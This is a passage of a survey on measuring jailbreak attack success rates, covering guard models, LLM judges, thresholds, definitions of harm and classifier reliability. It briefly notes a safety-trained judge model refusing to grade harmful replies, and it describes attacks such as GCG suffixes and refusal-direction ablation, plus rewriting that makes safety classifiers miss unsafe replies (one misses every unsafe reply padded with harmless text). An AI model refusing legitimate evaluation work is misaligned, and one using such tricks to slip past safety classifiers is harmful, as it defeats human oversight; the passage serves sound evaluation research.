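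Llama Guard's developers sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to follow whatever list of categories it receives. Testers can therefore change the policy by editing that list. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each. Because the list can vary, an ASR measured with Llama Guard is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which categories the model received.

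WildGuard gives three verdicts: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Rao and colleagues separate the last two because a harmless question can get a harmless answer or an unnecessary refusal, and both are safe. They trained WildGuard on 86,759 items, many of them synthetic, and used GPT-4 to check the labels of replies written by open models. In an audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority 95% of the time on refusals and 92% on prompt harm, but only 82% on reply harm. Human labellers also agreed with each other least about reply harm. On WildGuard's test set, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for reply harm. An ASR relies on the reply-harm verdict, which had the lowest agreement in both comparisons.

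*ShieldGemma* (2024), from Google, describes guard models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model checks text for one type of harm at a time and outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the text violates the rule. The overall score is the highest probability of a violation across the harm types. The training examples are mostly synthetic. To reduce labelling, the developers mainly chose examples that were hard for an earlier model to classify, and three people labelled each one.

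Developers' own comparisons of these models are not very informative. On ShieldGemma's test set of replies, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an F1 of 0.753 and WildGuard has 0.656. But ShieldGemma's score uses the threshold that gives the best F1 on that data, while WildGuard gave only a fixed yes or no. The test set also follows ShieldGemma's definitions of harm.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran four classifiers with default settings on the same 100 replies from a public dataset. Half of the replies were unsafe by majority vote of three human labellers.

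| Classifier | TPR | False positive rate (FPR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

WildGuard does far better than ShieldGemma, which missed half of the 50 unsafe replies, but differs from Llama Guard 3 by only one reply. ShieldGemma probably missed some of them because its list of harms has no category for fraud or hacking. Eiras and colleagues add that three of the classifiers came out after the dataset, and that some may have trained on it or on similar data. The HarmBench classifier is the exception, so its lower score may be the fairest of the four.

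### Guard models from 2025 and 2026

Newer guard models often give more than two labels. The *Qwen3Guard* models, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), the generative version also outputs the type of harm and whether a reply is a refusal, and a tester extracts these labels with a pattern match. To calculate an ASR, the tester has to decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. Counting it as unsafe can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged.

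*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also introduces a streaming version, which labels every token while the chatbot is still writing, so an operator can stop a harmful reply partway through. *NExT-Guard* (2026) labels a whole reply unsafe if a streaming classifier raises an alarm at any point. Under this rule, a long reply has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a short one.

*DARWIN* (2026) compares six guard models as prompt classifiers and uses several rules to turn their outputs into binary verdicts. Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and Nemotron Safety Guard v3 output a safe or unsafe label. Granite Guardian 4.1 answers yes or no to whether the text is harmful. YuFeng-XGuard outputs a code for the type of risk, and every code except the one for "safe" counts as unsafe. For ShieldGemma, the rule compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

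### From two logits to a label

A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In Llama Guard's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so a tester can get a score from the first token of the verdict. If $z_u$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $z_s$ is the logit for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" when considering only these two tokens is

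$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

The probability of "unsafe" depends only on the difference between the "safe" and "unsafe" logits. Equal logits give 0.5, and an "unsafe" logit that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88. Inan and colleagues use the first token's probability directly, which gives nearly the same number when other tokens have almost no probability.

The tester then picks a threshold and labels a reply unsafe if $p$ reaches it. Suppose five replies get these logits, and that A, B and C are truly unsafe:

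| Reply | Logit for "unsafe" | Logit for "safe" | $p$ | Label at 0.50 | Label at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unsafe) | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.97 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| B (unsafe) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.65 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| C (unsafe) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.40 | Safe | Unsafe |
| D (safe) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.38 | Safe | Unsafe |
| E (safe) | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.02 | Safe | Safe |

At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier misses C and the ASR is 40%. At 0.35, it catches C but also flags D, and the ASR doubles to 80%. The true rate is 60%, but the scores of C and D are so close that a threshold between 0.35 and 0.50 can separate them only narrowly, if at all.

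Many testers don't choose a threshold and just read the verdict the guard model writes, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.50 if the model always writes the more probable of the two tokens. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which classifies Bangla prompts with a simpler statistical model, instead uses a deliberately chosen threshold of 0.43 in its experiments, to balance missed harm against false alarms. It keeps a second setting of 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more harm. A text scoring 0.40, like reply C, would be classified as unsafe at 0.35 but safe at 0.43.

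*ShieldGemma* has a more general formula for the probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\mathrm{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\mathrm{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\mathrm{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values used in the paper's main results, this formula is the same as the two-token one above. A higher $T$ or $\alpha$ pulls every score towards 0.5, which never changes a label at a threshold of 0.50 but can at other thresholds. With $T=2$, reply C would score 0.45 instead of 0.40, which would change its label to unsafe at a threshold of 0.43.

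For the same reason, a high AUPRC doesn't guarantee good verdicts. A classifier can achieve one by scoring unsafe replies above safe ones, even if all the scores fall below the tester's threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, ranks examples about as well as the best existing models and has the strongest overall results at a fixed threshold. LLaDA-Guard also calculates its score differently. It compares how probable the text is given the label "safe" and given the label "unsafe", rather than how probable each verdict is given the text.

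### Prompted LLM judges

An LLM can act as a judge with just a prompt, without being trained for the task. By 2024, hosted chat models such as GPT-4 had become the most common way to score jailbreaks in the papers that Ran and colleagues reviewed. The prompts set very different criteria. With one, the judge checks whether the reply answers the question or refuses, so a useless answer could count as a success. With another, it checks whether the text is harmful, so an off-topic insult could count. With a third, it rates from 1 to 10 how fully the reply violates guidelines and completes the task, and the tester has to convert the rating into a yes or no. Ran and colleagues found that many of these prompts had not been thoroughly checked, which would mean comparing a sample of verdicts with human ones.

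Judges can give scores as well as words if the provider reveals token probabilities. Inan and colleagues couldn't calculate an AUPRC for GPT-4 in 2023 because they didn't have these probabilities. In 2024, ShieldGemma's developers obtained the log probability of GPT-4's first token and converted it to a probability of a violation.

Some language models fail as safety classifiers when given only a prompt. When Inan and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama 2 7B the same task as Llama Guard, it produced only malformed output. Safety training can also make a model refuse the task, as the judge in *RSI Arena* did when asked to grade harmful replies. Ran and colleagues suspect this is why none of the papers they reviewed used an ordinary Llama model as a judge.

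### How GPT-4's verdicts trained the HarmBench classifier

Mazeika and colleagues wanted a model that was as accurate as a GPT-4 judge but would never change. They first wrote rules for what counts as a success and had people label about 600 replies. They then adjusted GPT-4's prompts until its verdicts agreed well with the human majority. They used separate prompts for standard requests, requests with a document, and requests with an image.

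The next stage was distillation, which means training a smaller model to copy a larger one's output. It started from Llama 2 13B Chat and ran for 15 rounds:

1. The researchers collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies from 10 to 20 chat models, using templates to vary the kinds of reply.
2. GPT-4 and the current version of the Llama classifier both labelled every reply.
3. The replies on which they disagreed went into a growing pool, with GPT-4's labels.
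4. The researchers fine-tuned the original Llama 2 13B Chat on the whole pool, which gave the classifier for the next round.

Training on disagreements focuses on replies the small model gets wrong. It also makes the small model copy GPT-4's mistakes, because no person checks the labels in the pool.

The finished classifier agreed with the human labels more often than earlier methods did:

| Method | Standard requests | Requests with a document | Overall |
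|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM as judge | 65.67% | 62.5% | 64.29% |
| Llama Guard | 68.41% | 64.0% | 66.94% |
| AdvBench refusal phrases | 71.14% | 67.5% | 69.93% |
| GPTFuzz (fine-tuned RoBERTa model) | 77.36% | 71.5% | 75.42% |
| GPT-4 with the prompt from PAIR, an attack method | 89.8% | 85.5% | 88.37% |
| HarmBench classifier | 94.53% | 90.5% | 93.19% |

The HarmBench classifier seems to beat GPT-4, its teacher model, but GPT-4's row in the table uses a prompt from another paper. The table has no row for GPT-4 with the prompts that Mazeika and colleagues tuned.

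### What the validation set contains

The human-labelled replies came from all the target models and baseline attacks in the HarmBench study. The researchers picked equal numbers of successes and failures, as judged by their own classifier. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 400 replies to standard requests and 200 replies to requests with a document. The comparison leaves out copyright requests and requests with images.

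An even split is useful for comparing classifiers, but false alarms matter more when most replies are safe, as in the earlier example of 1,000 replies. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are misses. On Eiras and colleagues' 100 replies, the same classifier wrongly flagged 22% of safe replies and missed 12% of unsafe ones, so an ASR based on it would probably be too high for a target model that usually refuses.

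The 93.19% is also probably somewhat optimistic, because Mazeika and colleagues tuned GPT-4's prompts on these same replies and tracked the Llama classifier's accuracy on them from round to round. Nobody had adapted the earlier methods to HarmBench's labelling rules, and some measure something else, such as whether the reply is a refusal, so part of the gap in the table reflects different definitions of success. The paper doesn't report how often its human labellers agreed with one another, so we can't tell how close 93% is to the best any classifier could do. The set also contains no replies from later models or attacks.

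HarmBench includes a second classifier, made from Mistral 7B with half of the training pool, so that researchers can develop an attack without using the classifier that gives the final score. On the human-labelled set, the main classifier made 41 errors and the second made 51, and both misjudged the same 26 replies. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to share only three or four. An attack developed to fool the second classifier will therefore probably fool the main one fairly often too, although Mazeika and colleagues consider the two distinct enough to use in this way.

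### Cost, reproducibility and updates

| Kind of classifier | Cost | Can others reproduce the verdicts? | Effect of a provider's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Almost none | Yes, with the same list | None |
| Hosted moderation service | A request to the provider for each reply | Only while the same version is available | Scores may change |
| Open guard model | Hardware to run it | Yes, with the same weights, input and settings | None unless the tester switches version |
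| Hosted LLM judge | A fee for each reply | Only with the same prompt and version | Verdicts may change |

Human labelling costs more than any of these. One team in Ran and colleagues' review paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. A guard model needs suitable hardware, but a tester can run it on any number of replies without paying a provider. Eiras and colleagues ran all four of their guard models at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. They left out error bars because a rerun should give the same verdicts.

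Hosted models don't offer that assurance. Mazeika and colleagues warn that these models can change without notice and may be gone within a year, which is largely why they trained a fixed classifier. If a judge starts flagging more replies as unsafe between two tests, the target model's ASR will rise even if the target hasn't changed. Ran and colleagues raise the same concern, but neither paper measures how much an update changes the verdicts. Using a dated version of the judge helps until the provider withdraws it. Testers can also rescore a saved set of old replies after each update to see how much of a change in the ASR comes from the judge.

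A classifier with fixed weights can't learn to recognise new kinds of reply. Ran and colleagues' toolkit, also called JailbreakEval, makes it easier to check one classifier against others. It runs phrase lists, moderation services, guard models and LLM judges from a single command, and it can combine their verdicts by vote. Voting helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes, so a phrase list and two unrelated guard models may work better together than three models trained on GPT-4's labels.

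## What the classifier counts as unsafe

A classifier can apply its rule accurately and still measure something other than what the tester intended. "Unsafe" can mean that the target model did what the instruction asked, or that its reply could cause harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, call the first instruction compliance and the second harmful consequence. A single yes-or-no label merges the two, and papers often don't specify which they measure.

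### Compliance and harm

Most replies either comply with the instruction and cause harm, or do neither. A refusal does neither, and a working set of instructions for a crime does both. But some replies do only one. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model asked for fake news wrote a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and noted that it was false. It produced the requested kind of text, but the headline would mislead hardly anyone.

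| Reply | Did the model do what the instruction asked? | Could the reply cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for a weapon | Yes | Yes |
| Weapon instructions with steps that wouldn't work | Yes, but badly | Probably not directly |
| An obviously absurd fake-news story | Yes, in form | Hardly |
| A sauce recipe in answer to a request for a bomb | No | No |
| Hate speech in answer to a request about fraud | No | Yes |

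In another real case, the model agreed to the request and then described how to make a sauce. A check for refusal phrases would probably count this as a successful attack, because the reply contains no refusal.

Whether the classifier should judge compliance or consequences depends on the purpose of the test. Compliance matters for checking whether safety training holds, since a model that writes faulty weapon instructions on request may write better ones after an upgrade. Consequences matter more for estimating the danger to the public.

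For their own human labels, Wan and colleagues combined the questions differently depending on how severe the request was. For weapons, hacking, malware and serious violence, a reply counts as a success if the model agrees and gives steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, defamation and insults, the text must plausibly cause harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction don't count. This seems a sensible compromise, but another tester could reasonably require working instructions in the first group or count the jokes in the second.

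Consequences are also harder to judge than compliance. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may not know whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history is true. That annotator may accept an invented claim as plausible.

### Where papers get their definitions

To see how researchers handle this choice, Wan and colleagues searched six collections of computing and AI papers in June 2025. Of the 433 papers they found, they kept the 76 that used red teaming on text-based models or agents, and 66 of those reported an ASR. Only 5 of the 76 wrote their own definition of harm, while 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model, and 23 gave none (some papers did more than one of these things). For the list of harms, 53 papers reused an existing one and 4 proposed a new one.

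If a paper doesn't define harm, its working definition is whatever its classifier counts as unsafe. In the review, 39 papers used a trained safety classifier, most often a version of Llama Guard, 35 used an LLM judge, 14 used refusal phrases and 13 used human labels. A paper that runs Llama Guard with its standard settings adopts Meta's list of forbidden categories. One judge prompt in the review requests only a harm rating from 1 to 5, so the definition of harm depends on what the judge model learned in training.

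These counts cover major-conference papers that call their work red teaming. The search may have missed industry reports, preprints and jailbreak papers that use other terms. Each paper had only one initial reader, so it is unknown how often two readers would have agreed on a paper's classification.

Scale Labs wrote its own definitions of harm for its retired set of 1,000 requests, and warned that definitions would probably differ between companies. It separated "high harm" from "low harm" and ranked models only by their rate of high-harm violations. It also published a combined rate for reference, so readers could use the broader definition instead.

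### Eight classifiers on the same replies

Wan and colleagues then measured how much the choice matters. They used the 520 behaviours in AdvBench to test two Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two attacks. One attack, GCG, searches for text that, when added after the request, makes the model less likely to refuse. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal calculations to suppress refusals. Eight classifiers judged all 2,080 replies.

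The first author labelled the 1,040 replies from the GCG attack by hand, without seeing the classifiers' labels, and counted 48 successes. All four LLM judges in the table are GPT-4o with prompts from earlier papers. Two of the prompts require a yes or no answer and two require scores. One prompt of each kind includes criteria for harm.

| Classifier | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Cohen's kappa with human labels | Successes missed, of 48 | Extra replies flagged |
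|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| Judge, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| Judge, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
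| Judge, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| Judge, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The lowest and highest ASRs, 1.9% and 7.7%, come from the same 520 Llama-3 replies. The HarmBench classifier flagged 10 of them and OpenAI's service flagged 40.

The eight classifiers disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 replies, including 39 of the 48 that humans labelled as successes. They unanimously rejected 918 replies, mostly easy cases, and unanimously accepted only 10. When a model usually refuses, the ASR depends almost entirely on the disputed replies.

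Some disagreements between classifiers come from different definitions of harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 once wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes-or-no judge with criteria treated it as parody. Other disagreements are plain errors. OpenAI's service flagged many refusals to explain how to make a bomb, though such refusals aren't harmful under any reasonable definition.

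The comparison leaves out a ninth classifier, which was built to detect toxic language. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 replies and none of the 48 successful ones, because most successful replies to AdvBench give harmful instructions in ordinary language.

The kappa values measure how closely each classifier matched one person's criterion, so they aren't a general ranking of classifiers. The first author wrote that criterion after a trial run on 520 similar replies, and nobody else labelled the same items. The test covers one English dataset, two fairly old open models and one judge model. The prompt for Llama Guard 3 left out the official list of hazard categories, so its kappa of 0.79 may not reflect normal use. These limits don't weaken the finding that the classifiers disagree, because that comparison doesn't use the human labels.

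### Why two classifiers ranked the models in opposite order

Human labelers judged that GCG succeeded on 22 Llama-2 replies and 26 Llama-3 replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). Six of the eight classifiers also gave the two models unsafe rates within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier marked a higher share of replies as unsafe for Llama-2 (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama-3), while OpenAI's service marked a higher share for Llama-3 (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama-2).

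The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 human-labelled successes on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier counts a reply as unsafe only if it is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, while the annotator counted any text that could plausibly do harm. On Llama-2 the classifier missed only 5 of 22. The gap between the models therefore reflects how this classifier handles Llama-3's fake news more than it reflects which model is safer.

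OpenAI's service made the opposite error by flagging refusals. Of the 40 Llama-3 replies that it flagged, the annotator counted 34 as failures, and 32 of these contained a refusal phrase. Most were refusals of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service receives only the reply, and a refusal that names the weapon seems to be enough to get flagged. Without those 32 replies, it would have flagged 8, or 1.5% of all Llama-3 replies. The service also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 successes that it missed across both models.

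Statistical testing wouldn't have kept a tester from being misled here. The difference between the models measured with the HarmBench classifier had a p-value of 0.03, but it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference measured with OpenAI's service remained significant after the correction, even though it came mainly from flagged refusals. A significance test doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so it can't detect that a classifier treats two models' refusals differently.

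The comparison between attacks was much more stable. Every classifier gave refusal-direction ablation a higher ASR than GCG, by 58.1 to 91.0 percentage points. That difference is large enough that changing the definition of unsafe doesn't change which attack ranks higher, but its exact size is uncertain because nobody labelled the ablation replies by hand. On Llama-2, ablation's ASR was 76.5% when refusals were detected by matching phrases and 91.2% when Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. The phrase list probably explains part of this discrepancy, since its 37 entries include "never" and "is not", which can easily occur in a long reply that complies.

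### Moving the threshold

Calculating an ASR from a judge's scores requires a threshold, and researchers set it differently. Wan and colleagues first counted a reply as a success if the judge without criteria gave it at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave an ASR of 4.6%. Some papers in their review count only the maximum score. Under that rule, the ASR on the same scores fell to 1.3%, and kappa with the human labels fell from 0.65 to 0.31.

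The choice of threshold had far less effect on the other scoring judge, which rates replies from 0 to 10. Its ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across the thresholds tried, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10. So a threshold matters most when many scores fall in the middle of the scale. Testers can check this by looking at the distribution of scores, but readers can't if a paper reports only the final ASR.

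### Does a judge follow the definition it is given?

One remedy is to put a clear criterion in the judge's prompt. This works only if the judge applies the criterion, and two studies from 2026 give different impressions of how closely judges follow such criteria.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested judges on records of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, often using software tools. Each judge read a record and a written safety policy, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers kept the record the same and changed the policy.

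In one test, a lenient policy replaced a strict one that covered the same risks, with wording such as "should avoid" in place of "must not". Four small commercial models used as judges changed their verdicts on 32% to 70.5% of 200 records. All but one of the 398 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should when a policy is relaxed, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy.

It is less clear whether the judges changed the right verdicts. Weng and colleagues took these 200 records from a dataset with separate human labels for strict and lenient readings. In their main sample of 300, the two labels differed for half the records. If the 200 records had a similar split, an ideal judge would change about half its verdicts, so DeepSeek-V3.2 would have changed too many (70.5%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few (32%).

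In another test, they reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same scope, exceptions, default rule and three other features. Verdicts can also vary when the prompt doesn't change at all, so the study subtracts that background rate:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{flip}} = P_{\mathrm{flip}} - P_{\mathrm{jitter}}$$

$P_{\mathrm{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after rewording, and $P_{\mathrm{jitter}}$ is the share of pairs of identical runs that disagree. $P_{\mathrm{jitter}}$ was 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, even at temperature 0, and 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With $P_{\mathrm{jitter}}$ subtracted from $P_{\mathrm{flip}}$, harmless rewording changed 1.1% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, about 3.5% for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku, and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Moving the policy's exceptions to a section at the front changed 9.1% for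 DeepSeek.

In Weng and colleagues' results, the real change altered at least 32% of verdicts, while no type of cosmetic rewording altered more than about 10%. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. But cosmetic rewording that alters even a few percent of verdicts is a problem when a tester compares two models whose attack success rates are a few points apart.

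A flip is "unreasonable" when an equivalent rewording changes the verdict on a clear case. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips. The share was 31% for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, but rewording caused no more changes there than rerunning the same prompt did, so part of this share is probably ordinary variation between runs.

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found judges much harder to redirect. They tested 13 judges, three of them built for safety work, with a policy covering misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. In most of their tests, the judge decides whether a user's prompt is unsafe. Under the basic policy, neutral information about most of these subjects is safe, and content that promotes harm is unsafe.

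Removing the policy from the judges' instructions hardly affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges were using a similar definition they had already learned. The researchers then tried two altered policies. One counted all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a listed subject as unsafe, even a question about where to find self-harm resources. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

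Under a policy that made only ball sports unsafe, most judges classified texts about sports and school subjects almost perfectly. All the multilingual prompts were safe under the same policy, but several judges, including the Claude models, still labelled 15% to 45% of them unsafe. Renaming "unsafe" and "safe" as categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety, more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the altered policies. The judges seem able to apply the new rule but fall back on their training when the task is about safety.

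An ASR uses verdicts on replies, and there the problem looks smaller. Alloula and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing would score 50%. These are the averages for the multilingual set:

| Policy given to the judge | Prompts alone | Prompts with replies |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | 57.5% | 68.9% |
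| Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 68.4% |

When replies were included, the altered policies lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points instead of 10 to 13. On a public set of 1,000 replies to potentially unsafe requests, one altered policy lowered accuracy by 5 points and another raised it by 2. The renaming trick isn't a dependable fix either, since it lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4% on the multilingual replies under the "any mention" policy.

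The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Weng and colleagues made one policy more lenient and mainly measured the direction of the changes, while Alloula and colleagues compared every verdict with the answer that the new policy required. One of the policies in the Alloula study also reversed the usual treatment of whole subjects. However, the judges hardly followed that study's "any mention" policy, even though it was a shift in strictness much like the one Weng and colleagues made. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many borderline records, which may partly explain the difference because such records give a judge more room to change its verdict.

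Testers can't detect this problem from a judge's record on ordinary benchmarks. Alloula and colleagues found no reliable link between a judge's accuracy and how well it adapted to a new policy. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. A tester with an unusual criterion should therefore check the judge on replies where that criterion and the usual one give different answers.

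Giving the judges missing facts worked better than changing the policy's definition of "unsafe". Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, and gave the judges short explanations of the unfamiliar terms. The average F1 score rose by 0.06, about 10%, while irrelevant explanations made little difference. Explanations brought no consistent benefit in the multilingual set, where the judges mostly had this knowledge already.

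### Scoring how much help a reply gives

Other researchers have proposed replacing the single yes or no with a score. The StrongREJECT question set comes with a method that scores how specific and convincing the help in a reply is, so a vague reply that doesn't refuse should count for less than a detailed one.

Testers who want a rate from a score of this kind still face the problem of choosing a threshold. They can avoid it by reporting an average, such as FORTRESS's average risk score, but an average doesn't show how the help was spread across replies. Specific and convincing instructions can also be wrong, so a weapon design that wouldn't work may still score high. Checking whether it would work takes an expert or a test, and most testers can't safely arrange either.

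JADES, which Chu, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits the judgement into sub-questions and scores the reply on those. This can expose a reply that opens confidently but leaves out most of what the user asked for. According to Wan and colleagues, stricter scoring of this type lowers the reported ASRs of popular attacks, which suggests that simpler classifiers had been counting many incomplete answers as successes.

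Using sub-questions requires more judgements for every reply and more decisions by the tester. Someone or something has to choose the sub-questions, and the result depends on whether they cover the parts that matter. FORTRESS uses a separate rubric for each request, which Knight and colleagues intended to be more reliable than one general rubric. This is practical for about 1,000 requests written by experts, but much less so for 20,000 generated ones.

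### Rating the jailbreak instead of the reply

A single harmful reply is also weak evidence of how serious a jailbreak is, because the jailbreak might work once for a skilled user or repeatedly for anyone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that AI companies listen to outside testers' reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of those companies before release.

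In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft severity rating for jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rating has four parts, each scored from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

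| Part | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | The model performs much as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
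| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two parts measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other parts can move it. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic may score 0 for capability gain because attackers can already buy that service. It would score higher if the model made the attack better than anything for sale. A tester who asks only whether the model complied would count both cases as equally successful.

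This is much more detailed than an ASR, but it takes more work because raters have to know what attackers can already do, and the draft applies only to cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on the rating in the meantime.

The scores also depend on when someone assigns them. Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021, in a similar draft scale that it proposed in July 2026. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high severity rating. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. This is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it means that a severity score can fall without the model becoming better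 at refusing.

### The case for keeping yes or no

In Wan and colleagues' tests, the yes-or-no judge agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.81 when the prompt included criteria, and the scoring judge at 0.71. Without criteria, the values were 0.76 and 0.65. This is weak evidence that binary judging is more accurate, because the prompts differed in other ways and the human labels were also yes or no, which may have favoured the yes-or-no judge. But the results do show that a finer scale doesn't necessarily bring a judge closer to human opinion.

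A binary label is also easier to check. Two people can label the same replies and discuss any disagreements. With a 5-point scale, they also need to agree on what separates a 2 from a 3, and a tester who wants the rate of unsafe replies will discard most of that detail anyway when applying a threshold to the scores.

Measures of how widely a jailbreak works often depend on a yes-or-no verdict for each request. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. This requires deciding what counts as success, so the definition of harm affects this measure as much as it affects an attack success rate.

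A classifier can give separate binary labels for whether the model complied and whether the reply could cause harm, much as WildGuard already separates refusal from harm. The absurd fake-news story would then count towards the compliance rate but not the harm rate.

Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state how their criterion uses compliance and consequence, choose a classifier that fits it, and check the classifier on a small labelled sample. They also ask researchers to report the judge's prompt, model version and threshold, and suggest using more than one classifier for comparisons. Under a binary label, a usable hint and a complete manual still count as the same success. But each of the eight classifiers in their experiment flagged between 33 and 68 of the 1,040 GCG replies, so a tester could have read the flagged replies to judge how bad the failures were.

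## How often the classifier is wrong, and on which replies

Even when a tester and a classifier's developer agree completely on what counts as unsafe, the classifier will get some replies wrong, and some kinds of reply far more often than others. Developers usually publish one accuracy figure, measured on one collection of labelled replies. That figure reliably predicts the classifier's accuracy on a new test only if the new replies resemble the labelled ones. In red teaming they often don't, because each jailbreak and each target model produces its own kind of text.

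### The same content in a different style

Eiras and colleagues measured how much a reply's style affects safety classifiers, using the same 100 labelled replies on which they had compared four open classifiers. Another language model rewrote every reply as a bulleted list, as a formal news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed which replies were harmful. The researchers also made versions that kept the reply's wording but added harmless text after it, or both before and after it.

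Each cell below gives the percentage of the 50 unsafe replies that the classifier missed, then the percentage of the 50 safe replies that it wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story | Harmless text after | Harmless text on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2 / 12 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 10 | 12 / 6 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 12 | 4 / 16 | 2 / 18 | 8 / 6 | 28 / 4 |
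| HarmBench classifier | 12 / 22 | 14 / 16 | 24 / 20 | 36 / 14 | 24 / 8 | 12 / 16 |
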